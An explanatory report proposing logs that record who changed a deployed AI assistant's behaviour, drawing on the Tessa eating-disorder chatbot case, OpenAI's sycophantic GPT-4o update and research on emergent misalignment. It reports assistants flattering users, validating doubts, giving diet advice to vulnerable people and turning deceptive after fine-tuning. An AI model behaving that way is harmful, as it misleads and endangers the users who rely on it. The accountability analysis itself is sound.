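# Persona change logs for deployed AI assistants: recording who changed an assistant's behaviour, when, and on whose authority

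## What a persona change log is and which disputes it is for

A persona change log is a record of every change that can alter how a deployed AI assistant behaves towards its users. Each entry records what changed, when, who changed it and on whose authority. The log has to span several companies because an assistant is often the work of more than one. One company trains the language model, another may build a product on it, and a third may offer that product under its own name. Each can alter the assistant's behaviour without telling the others.

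### The Tessa dispute

At the end of May 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) took down Tessa, a chatbot on its website, because it was giving diet tips to people who came to it about eating disorders. One of them was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

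Tessa's designers had tried to prevent this. University researchers built it as a closed system, with a decision tree of prewritten answers, and tested it in a clinical trial before NEDA put it online in February 2022. The software company Cass (formerly X2AI) ran it for NEDA from the start. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that later in 2022 Cass added a generative component to its chatbots, including Tessa. This allowed Tessa to compose answers that nobody had written in advance.

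NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told the Journal, "We were not consulted about that and we did not authorize that." Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, replied that his company had acted within its contract with NEDA, which paid nothing for the service. He told Michigan Public that the feature was part of a "systems upgrade" and that NEDA's contract included the change. Thompson answered that nobody had ever told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused.

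NEDA initially gave a different account, telling Cheddar News in a statement that someone had hacked the chatbot. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that NEDA blamed "bad actors" and insisted that its arrangement with Cass left no room for generative programming. Some days later, Thompson told The New York Times, for *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023), that she was still waiting for Cass to explain how the content had got into a closed program. Cass seems to have been no quicker to find the explanation, since Thompson quoted Rauws to TheWrap as still trying to determine how "a closed system" had delivered such advice. If she quoted him correctly, he was describing as closed a system that, by his own later account, his company had opened up the year before.

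Four facts would have settled most of this:

- What changed. Rauws spoke of an "enhanced question and answer feature", a phrase that a busy client could easily read past. A useful entry would have said that Tessa could now answer outside its script. It would also have needed a reliable description of the starting point, and even that is in doubt: *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* notes that researchers reported Tessa as rule-based although it also included a "proprietary AI algorithm".
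- When. The press accounts date the upgrade only to 2022. In October of that year NEDA passed on screenshots in which Tessa urged the director of another eating-disorders charity, Monika Ostroff, to choose "healthy" snacks. Rauws says that this was prewritten text and had nothing to do with generative AI. If Cass switched the feature on after October, the date alone proves him right; if before, the question stays open.
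- Who did it. Nobody disputes that Cass made the upgrade. The snack advice is another matter, because the psychologist who helped lead the original team, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, denies that her team wrote it, and Ostroff suspected NEDA of either writing it or failing to test it.
- Under which clause. Rauws invoked the contract, but neither Michigan Public nor The Wall Street Journal quotes the words he relied on.

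Thompson and Rauws may both have been telling the truth. A vendor can have permission to upgrade its software under a general clause and still never mention a particular upgrade, so a log has to record permission and notice separately. Notice is also in dispute here. Rauws says that early in 2023 NEDA itself alerted Cass to an answer from the generative feature that broke its guidelines, and Thompson says she does not know which event he means. A dated copy of that exchange might have shown whether NEDA had learned of the feature months before the scandal.

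Small repairs also count as changes, because they alter what the next user reads. Someone quickly removed the snack advice after Ostroff complained, and Rauws told the Journal that Cass could fix user-reported flaws in less than an hour. Even a purely scripted chatbot changes this way, since its designers keep refining the conversations as people use it, which *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* describes as part of the method.

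A persona change log is relevant to disputes about who altered an assistant's behaviour. The dispute between NEDA and Cass was between a client and its vendor, but other parties can have similar ones. A user may complain that an assistant has stopped offering a human adviser. A company may blame its model supplier for a colder tone that its own staff caused by editing the instructions. A regulator may want to know which of three firms loosened a safety filter. A log is of little help in judging whether the altered behaviour was harmful. Ostroff made this point about Tessa when she said that for a person with an eating disorder it makes no difference whether a script or a generative model produced the advice.

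### The deployment chain and its components

The organisations between a model and its users form the deployment chain. The provider trains or serves the model. The integrator builds an assistant on the model for someone else. The deployer offers the assistant to users under its own name. One firm can fill two of these roles, and outsiders do not always assign them the same way. The AI Incident Database's *Cass* page lists Cass as both developer and deployer of Tessa, and also lists NEDA as a deployer. By the definitions here, Cass was the integrator and NEDA was the deployer. Neither Michigan Public nor the Journal names the provider of the generative model.

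An assistant's persona is the character it presents: its tone, its values and its way of treating users. A stance is a measurable disposition within the persona, such as how often the assistant refuses, flatters or offers a human adviser. A stance can change while the persona looks much the same from outside. Tessa kept its name and its place on NEDA's website, but it changed in how readily it would recommend a calorie deficit to someone who had just mentioned an eating disorder. A tester could have measured that change by counting the recommendations.

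Several components together produce the persona, and a change to any of them can move a stance.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, examined 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed by outsiders. These prompts set the assistant's identity, its tools, its output format and when it refuses or escalates. The study estimates that about 58 percent of the classified words concern tools and protocols and only about 5 percent concern safety policy. These shares are rough, since the classifier got 35 of 48 sampled passages right. Still, the rules that shape a persona evidently sit inside a long operating manual, where an engineer may edit them while working on something else.

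More than one party writes these instructions. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the provider sets baseline rules, developers and deployers add instructions for their use case, and users add preferences, which have the lowest priority. The model's output can reflect all of these at once, although the parties do not fully see one another's constraints. A deployer who reads only its own layer may therefore miss the cause of a change in the assistant's behaviour.

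The retrieval corpus is the collection of documents that an assistant searches and quotes from when it answers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that the corpus's owners can update it independently of the model, and often do so continuously. If somebody replaces one leaflet, the assistant's advice may change even though the model and the prompt stay the same.

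Tools are outside functions an assistant can call, for example to search the web or look up an account. Safety classifiers are separate filters that check a user's message or a draft reply and can block it. Routing is the choice of which of a company's models answers a given message. A firm might send short questions to a cheaper model, so users would get replies from two models with slightly different characters under one name. A company can change any of these without changing the main model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) therefore counts an undisclosed change to a classifier or routing policy as a silent update, meaning a change that materially affects behaviour and is not disclosed to the public.

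The escalation threshold is the score or rule that determines when a conversation passes to a human, a crisis service or the authorities. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, uses a simple version. According to the UK government's record of its *Digital Assistant*, the chatbot collects some basic data when it cannot answer a question and passes the query to contact-centre staff. In a debt or mental-health service, the same kind of rule determines who gets to speak to a person. An operator who raises the threshold can sharply reduce the number of people who do, without changing the assistant's script.

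### How the log differs from conversation logs, release notes and system cards

Companies already keep or publish three kinds of record that people confuse with a change log.

| Record | Question a reader can answer with it | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Persona change log | What changed in this assistant between two dates, who changed it, and on whose authority? | The words any particular user read |
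| Conversation log | What did this user and the assistant write to each other? | The reason the reply differs from last month's |
| Public release notes | What has the company announced about its product? | Unannounced changes, and changes by other companies in the chain |
| System or model card | How did the model perform in tests around its release? | The prompts, documents and filters that others added afterwards |

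Cesarano and Monperrus list requests, outputs, retrieved passages, tool calls and error data among the contents of a conversation log. Rauws presumably drew on such records when he told The New York Times that the generative feature had strayed from its guidelines only 0.1 percent of the time. The Times does not say what he was counting, but it reports 28,000 messages to Tessa over a single holiday weekend, and 0.1 percent of those would be 28. Nobody could work out such a rate from a change log, but the messages would not show whether NEDA had agreed to the feature.

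Release notes are more like a change log, since they carry dates and describe changes, but a company writes them about its own product for an audience it chooses. Abraham and Bucknall scored the disclosure practices of nine providers and found that release notes cover launches more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. The notes also rarely help with a particular assistant, because they don't include changes such as a new paragraph that an integrator added to a client's system prompt.

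Providers report a model's test results, abilities and limits in system cards and model cards, which are useful evidence of what the model was like when somebody tested it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, call such documents snapshots at a point in time, and observe that engineering records track changes but often omit who approved them and why. In the Tessa case, the nearest equivalent to a system card was the clinical trial. Its results described the closed system, so they no longer described what NEDA's visitors were using once Cass switched on the new feature.

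### Which parts already exist

The full log, which would record changes made by the provider, integrator and deployer in one sequence, is a proposal. It combines practices that different organisations already follow or that researchers have sketched, each covering part of what the log would do.

Published prompt histories are the closest public equivalent to a persona change log. Anthropic has posted dated system prompts for its Claude models, and Patsakis and colleagues used 31 of them, from July 2024 to May 2026. After its Grok chatbot brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts with every change publicly visible (Kachwala, 2025, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*).

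Patsakis and colleagues compared five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked versions for the same models. The published texts average 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the extra text covers tools and protocols. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the leaks are accurate. In four of the five pairs, however, the leaked file contains between 76 and 94 percent of the published text, measured in runs of five words, which suggests that those four leaks are broadly genuine. In the fifth pair the overlap is only 38 percent. On this evidence, the public archive is good for dating changes to the core rules of behaviour, but a reader who relied on it alone would miss edits to the rest of the prompt.

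Some companies keep changelogs for their policy documents. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, reproduces the one in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. It lists four versions between 19 December 2025 and 24 July 2026, each with a number, a date and a description. According to the latest entry, Anthropic revised a threshold for automated research to match another of its policies. The same format would suit an assistant's system prompt equally well, but the log has two gaps that would matter in a dispute. It has no column for who approved each change, and the three earlier versions were not available on the hosting portal when the researchers collected their material, so a reader there could not check the descriptions against the old texts.

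*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends a prompt registry. Each version of a system prompt gets a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters even one character. Every time the assistant runs, software compares the hash of the live prompt with the registered one, and a mismatch raises an alert and suspends the assistant until someone reviews the change. This would catch an unrecorded edit to the prompt at once, but not a provider's change to the underlying model.

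These records are not linked to one another. Cesarano and Monperrus find that AI systems depend on couplings between their components, such as the one between a prompt and the output format that other software requires. They also find that no existing tool tracks these couplings, and that operators cannot return a system to an earlier combination of components known to work. Three companies could each keep an excellent history of their own part and still be unable to say which model, prompt, documents and filters were in use for a particular user on a particular day.

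## Which changes can alter an assistant's stance

Whoever keeps the log must decide which components it covers before joining these separate histories. Nine kinds of component can change an assistant's stance, and the evidence is uneven. Researchers have run controlled experiments on retraining and system prompts. The best figures for routing and numerical precision come from engineers' reports on faults that made answers worse. Those reports show that a minor technical change can affect a great many users, but they don't measure flattery, refusal or referral to a human.

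### Model weights and post-training

Weights are the numbers a language model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to a given text. The provider controls them, but some providers let customers fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it further on their own examples. An integrator or a deployer can therefore sometimes change the weights too.

Post-training shapes an assistant's manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of ideal replies. It then has the model write its own replies, rates them with several reward signals (such as correctness, safety and user approval) and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated replies more likely. The balance between the signals shapes the model's behaviour, so an engineer who gives user approval slightly more influence changes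 the persona without writing any instructions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI made a change of this kind to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the update.

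The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment, in the second account, was that each may have contributed to the combined model's sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

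Neither account gives the weights of the signals, but a hypothetical example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal carries 70 percent of the total influence, and each of three changes reduces its share by 10 percentage points. Any one change leaves it with a 60 percent majority, but all three leave it with 40 percent, less than the other signals combined.

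OpenAI did not catch the problem before launch. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but OpenAI did not specifically test new models for it before launch. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

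The events took little more than a week:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began the rollout, which it completed on Friday.
- Sunday 27 April: OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed the "last couple of GPT-4o updates", as Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap.
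- Monday 28 April: OpenAI started to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.
- Tuesday 29 April: OpenAI published its first account.
- Friday 2 May: OpenAI published its second.

In the first account, OpenAI mainly blamed its excessive focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it added the combined effect of the changes and the missing test as causes. It also said that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. A log entry based on the first account would have needed correction three days later. Altman spoke of more than one update, but both accounts concern only the last. If an earlier update had already moved the model in the same direction, comparing the versions before and after 24 April would understate the total change.

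Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared leaked copies of the system prompt from before and after the Sunday edit. The old text told the model to "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new text told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the old line did not cause the change in behaviour in late April, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt since long before then. A dated prompt history would have shown at once that this line alone could not explain the change.

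OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it and included too little in the release notes about what had changed. It concluded, "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch." A log of this period would need at least three entries, for the new model, the edited prompt and the rollback. Anyone who used ChatGPT throughout could have encountered three different configurations under that name.

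### How fine-tuning for one trait changes others

Several things changed at once in the GPT-4o case, so the cause is still partly uncertain. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, changed one thing at a time. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and had each reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten pairs and compared each with its original version on questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

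The warm models were more likely than the originals to give a wrong answer, by 7.4 percentage points on average (the paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points). When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 6.8 points for the plain question but 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, so the warm models were especially unreliable for people in distress, the users a warm persona is usually meant for.

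The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a provider that ran only those tests would have found almost nothing to record. When Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, reliability held up or improved in most conditions, so the warmth itself seems to have caused the errors. A provider might log the change to a warmer style as "friendlier tone", which would be accurate but would omit the errors that a user could complain about.

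Fine-tuning can also alter behaviour that has no visible connection with the training examples. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured it across thirteen training sets and eight open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy and deception, on subjects outside the training material.

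Their score divides the change in the rate of bad behaviour by the largest increase possible. If *r* is the rate before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, the score is (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*). For a model that misbehaves on 20 percent of the test items before and 60 percent after, the rate has risen by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, so the score is 0.5.

Averaged over all the training sets, the models' scores ranged from 0.001 (Qwen3.8-27B) to 0.565 (Ministral-3-14B). For sycophancy alone, the range was 0.000 to 0.438. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so part of its score may reflect reduced ability rather than a worse disposition. Qwen's apparent immunity may be due to its unusual architecture, which meant the fine-tuning method reached only part of the network. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between score and model size, but they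 trained each combination only once.

Other researchers question how robust the effect is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent cure came from a difference in the length of the training replies. Log-keepers still have reason to record fine-tunes. If the effect depends on such minor properties of the data, nobody can tell from a description of the training set whether a particular fine-tune will change the persona.

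Developers can use persona vectors to look for such movement inside the model. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite, and record its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it composes a reply. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and developers can use it to monitor a trait without retraining. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2025, found that narrow fine-tuning causes broad shifts in persona that can account for emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports this finding but objects that such explanations rest on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. The method also requires access to the activations, so a deployer that rents a closed model has to test the replies instead.

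### Published behaviour policies

Providers publish documents that state how their models should behave. OpenAI says it starts from the principles in its own document, the Model Spec, and then teaches its models to apply them. A revision to such a document can change what an assistant refuses, how cautiously it answers and when it involves other people, but only once someone has incorporated it into training, prompts or filters.

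An unchanged policy does not prove that an assistant's behaviour is unchanged. In April 2025, the Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but ChatGPT still flattered users when running GPT-4o.

A change can also take effect after the date it is announced. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give users under 18 less practical information about weapons and security systems, even where nothing suggested violent intent. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that users of every age would also get less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers obtained their weapons. OpenAI planned to phase in the measures over the following weeks and then adjust them, according to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*. A student researching a historical shooting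 might have got a full answer a week after the announcement and a partial one a month later. The log needs an entry for the announcement and another for each technical change that implemented it.

### System prompts and the size of a change

The system prompt is the easiest component to change, and each company in the chain can add to it. Its effect can approach that of retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt of a few lines, without fine-tuning, to tell two of their models to be warm. When users stated false beliefs, error rates rose by up to 14 percentage points in one model and 12 in the other. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning.

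A short instruction can also do unexpected damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two sentences that the company added in April 2026 to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. They told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had seen no decline in several weeks of testing. After users complained, it ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3 percent drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after release. The drop was in the quality of the work, not in stance, but a length limit could plausibly affect stance too, because a caveat or an offer of further help is easy to cut.

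Patsakis and colleagues compared leaked copies of the prompts for two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The later copy adds 16,946 words and drops 9,959. Of the added words, 10,262 concern tools and protocols and 1,574 concern legal matters. Ranking changes by size would put this revision far above the two sentences in Claude Code, although most of it explains how to operate software.

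In the leaked series that contains this pair, more than ten times as many words change at each step as in Anthropic's official series, so Patsakis and colleagues advise against reading leaked copies as a history of what ran in production. The prompt that Anthropic published grew by 859 words between the same two models, from 2,819 to 3,678. The study did not test whether any of the edits changed how the models behave, so word counts can help find edits but can't show which ones matter to a user.

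### Retrieved documents, memory and tools

The deployer usually controls the retrieval corpus. If a leaflet in it recommends calling an adviser, the assistant can repeat that advice, and a replacement leaflet that omits the telephone number can remove it. This mechanism is the main argument for logging such changes. Abraham and Bucknall list retrieval systems among the components whose modification should lead to disclosure, but they don't measure how much a changed document affects behaviour. The experiments on warmth offer indirect support, because adding one sentence about the user's sadness was enough to widen the gap in errors, and a retrieved passage also reaches the model as extra text beside the question. But those sentences were users' own words, and a model may treat a document differently.

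Memory is information the assistant carries over from earlier messages or conversations. A provider or integrator builds the feature, but its contents come from the user's history and often from preferences the user has set, so the assistant can take different stances when two people ask the same question on the same day. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that, under OpenAI's measures of autumn 2026, signs of possible violence in someone's recent chats can make ChatGPT more guarded even about questions that look innocent. The log should record a rule like this and the date it took effect. What the assistant remembers about a particular person belongs with that person's conversation records.

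Memory faults can also alter an assistant's stance. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it would discard its older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made it discard the reasoning on every later turn as well, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. Someone looking for a deliberate change to the assistant's manner would have found none.

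Tool permissions determine what an assistant can do besides write. The integrator or the deployer normally grants them, and the provider does so for its own chatbot. An assistant that can book an appointment with a nurse may offer to do so. Without that permission, it can only suggest that the user telephone, even though the prompt may describe the same helpful character in both cases. Prompt writers seem to think tools need careful handling. Among 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as NEVER or REQUIRED, Patsakis and colleagues counted 639 about tool protocols and 56 about harmful content. These counts don't measure the instructions' effect. Patsakis and colleagues also caution that a prompt may mention a tool that is not active, so the log should draw on the permission settings themselves.

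### Escalation thresholds

A deployer usually sets the escalation threshold, and a provider sets it for its own chatbot. OpenAI's rules on contacting the police are the best-known example. In August 2025 the company disclosed that staff reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations* quotes the test for referring a case to the police: "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases at that time, citing users' privacy.

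During 2026 OpenAI came under pressure to lower that threshold. Altman publicly apologised because the company had not alerted the police to alarming chats connected with a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, according to Engadget. TecnoAndroid reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. In the autumn it added measures that don't involve the police. ChatGPT can now end a conversation when a user seems persistently preoccupied with violence, and OpenAI can temporarily suspend the account and may notify the parents if it belongs to a child.

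The figure of 200 is hard to interpret without a dated record of the threshold for referral. OpenAI may have lowered the threshold, improved its detection or had more threatening conversations to review. If the August 2025 wording still applied in the third quarter, the first explanation is ruled out. A log entry for each version of the rule, with the number of referrals made under it, would help outsiders tell these explanations apart.

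An assistant's behaviour can also differ from the written rule. Income Magazine reports that Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, found that the teenage version of ChatGPT often warned parents late or not at all when minors discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A log entry for an alert rule is evidence of what the company intended, but checking whether the alerts went out requires the conversation records.

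### Classifiers and routing

A model's provider, host and deployer can each add a safety classifier to screen its inputs or outputs. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of Microsoft's Azure service, which by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. If a deployer moved from one service to the other, its assistant could refuse more or fewer questions even though the model and the system prompt stayed the same.

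Routing can switch a user to a different persona. OpenAI estimates the age of ChatGPT's users from their behaviour and moves those who are probably under 18 to a version with more protections. If OpenAI changes how it estimates age, the assistant will become less forthcoming with some adults, even though neither version has changed.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that from 5 August 2025 a routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how traffic was shared among servers, and two days later, in the worst hour, the figure reached 16 percent. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing also tended to send a user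 back to the same server, so some people got worse answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The fault again affected the quality of answers, but if the wrong servers had held a version with a different filter or prompt, stance would have varied between users in the same way.

### Decoding settings and numerical precision

Decoding settings control how the software picks each token, a word or piece of a word, from the probabilities the language model computes. The best known is temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Some services also let the integrator set the model's effort, meaning how much it reasons before it replies. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because long delays made the program seem frozen. Users found Claude Code less intelligent after the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

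Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. The provider or host chooses it, often to save memory or time, and may not disclose it. For example, Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a named four-bit format, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq does not state the precision at which it serves the same weights.

Numerical precision can affect which words an assistant produces. In the system Anthropic describes, some calculations ran at 16 bits and others at 32. They sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable, and that token could be dropped from consideration. Engineers added a partial workaround in December 2024. When they removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed a deeper fault it had masked. Removing a patch therefore deserves a log entry as much as adding one does. Anthropic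 reported no effect on stance, but one could still occur, because the first word or two of a reply can determine whether it continues as a refusal or an answer.

### Which changes belong in the log

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for public disclosure by providers, to replace the vague legal term "material change". The same triggers help to decide what a log should contain.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must then do |
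|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test results move beyond a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | The pattern of replies to a large, fixed set of prompts moves beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | Someone modifies a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier, retrieval, routing, tool access or the computing budget for each reply | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

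The first two depend on a measured effect, but the third does not. The proposal's numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and it leaves open which behaviours should count.

A log that recorded only changes with measured effects would be shorter and easier to read. Some assistants draw on documents that change every day. If the log records every change, a reader who wants to know why refusals doubled in June might have to search through four hundred entries about corrected opening hours. Staff who must write an entry for every trivial edit may also start to write them carelessly. Both problems grow with the number of companies in the chain.

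Evidence from the past two years still weighs against such a limit. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had no measured effect to log on 24 April 2025. Anthropic tested its length limit for weeks and found nothing. In experiments on emergent misalignment, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and asked them the eight questions that most studies use. The average rate of misaligned answers was zero, but a wider set of tests showed that discrimination had risen by 0.18 on their scale. A rule that depends on measurement would leave out changes whose effects the tests miss, and nobody knows what future complaints will be about.

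Such a rule also gives companies a reason to optimise for the test. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider could keep its model steady on the reference prompts while its other behaviour drifted. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders private ones, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it.

Combinations of changes are even harder to cover with a rule based on measured effects. Three changes can combine in four ways (three pairs and all three together), and ten can combine in 1,013. No company will test them all. In the spring of 2026 Claude Code had three separate faults, from the lower effort setting, the lost reasoning and the length limit. Each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, and only the first two overlapped. The complaints looked to Anthropic like one broad, inconsistent decline. To separate such causes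 later, engineers need the dates of all the changes, including those that seemed harmless at the time.

Logging every known component change is therefore the better rule, but the proposal needs three adjustments. The component trigger should include the model's weights, which Abraham and Bucknall's list omits. Otherwise an update like GPT-4o's would be logged only if it crossed one of the measured thresholds. The trigger should also cover memory, escalation thresholds, decoding settings and published policies. Finally, the measured triggers should determine only how much attention a logged change gets, for example whether someone must retest the assistant or notify the other companies.

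Drift testing can also reveal changes that nobody logged. Anthropic unintentionally misrouted a sixth of Sonnet 4's requests, and a deployer may never hear about a provider's unannounced update. If the assistant's behaviour changes and the log has no matching entry, the discrepancy should be logged as a finding.

The number of entries stays manageable if the log leaves out events that concern a single conversation. Those belong in the conversation log.

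| Component | Needs an entry | Does not need one |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and post-training | A new model version or fine-tune that reaches users, or a return to an old one | An experiment that no user meets |
| Published policy | Any revision of the text | A blog post that repeats the existing policy |
| System prompt | Any edit, including to the descriptions of tools | Today's date or a user's name, filled in automatically |
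| Retrieval corpus | Each batch of documents added, altered or deleted, and any change to the search method | The passages found for one question |
| Memory and personalisation | A new feature, or a new rule for using past chats | What the assistant remembers about one person |
| Tool permissions | A permission granted, narrowed or withdrawn | A single use of a tool |
| Escalation threshold | A new score, rule or destination | The referral of one user |
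| Classifiers and routing | A new filter, cut-off or routing rule, including routine changes to how servers share traffic | The route that one message took |
| Decoding and precision | A new default setting, number format or version of the sampling software | Chance differences between two replies |

The software that releases a change can write most of these entries, and it can group a day's document edits into one entry. Logging system prompt changes should take little work. Anthropic's official archive contains 12 dated prompts for its Sonnet models and 9 for its Opus models over almost two years. Patsakis and colleagues found that an average revision added and removed about 1,300 to 1,400 words in total, which a person can read in a few minutes.

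## What each log entry records

Each log entry has to record who asked for a prompt revision, who agreed to it and which users received it. A person can read a typical revision in minutes, but the text alone does not show these facts.

In a constructed example, a bank offers its customers a debt-advice assistant. An integrator built it on a hosted model, which the provider runs on its own servers, so neither the bank nor the integrator holds the weights. The assistant answers questions about arrears and repayment plans and can pass customers to the bank's human advisers. On 5 March 2026, the integrator adds "resolve in chat where possible" to the system prompt. The bank's product manager has approved the change as a way to make answers shorter.

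The complete entry might look like this. Everything in it is an invention, including the dates, numbers and codes.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Entry number and format | 0212, log format 1 |
| Component | System prompt, instructions on handling enquiries |
| Version before | 14, hash 7c1e09 |
| Version after | 15, hash b93a44; adds "resolve in chat where possible" |
| Actor and interface | A prompt engineer at the integrator, through the integrator's release tool |
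| Authority cited | Contract clause allowing the integrator to edit the prompt with the bank's approval |
| Approver | The bank's product manager, as a change to make answers shorter |
| Reason | Make answers shorter |
| Expected effect on stance | Briefer tone; no change in refusals or in offers of a human adviser |
| Tests run | Length of replies to a fixed set of questions; no test of offers of an adviser |
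| Surfaces and share of users | Web chat and mobile app; all users |
| Start and end of effect | 5 March 2026, 09:10 UTC; no end yet |
| Rollback target | Version 14 |
| Upstream entry | 0198, the model snapshot in use on that date |

Software can fill in most of these rows when it releases the change. The authority, the approval, the reason and the expected effect have to come from people.

### The component and its versions

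The component field lets someone investigating a complaint find every change to a particular setting, such as the escalation threshold. For a prompt, the field should also record which part changed. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Of the edits to an identifiable part of a prompt, 60 percent concerned instructions and constraints, and only 3 percent concerned the role the model plays. An investigator who searched only for edits to the assistant's role would miss most of what developers change.

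Each version needs a hash as well as a number, because people reuse labels, and two copies marked "version 2" could contain different commitments. *Silent Revision* found nine files that AI developers had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. In two of the nine, the changes were substantive.

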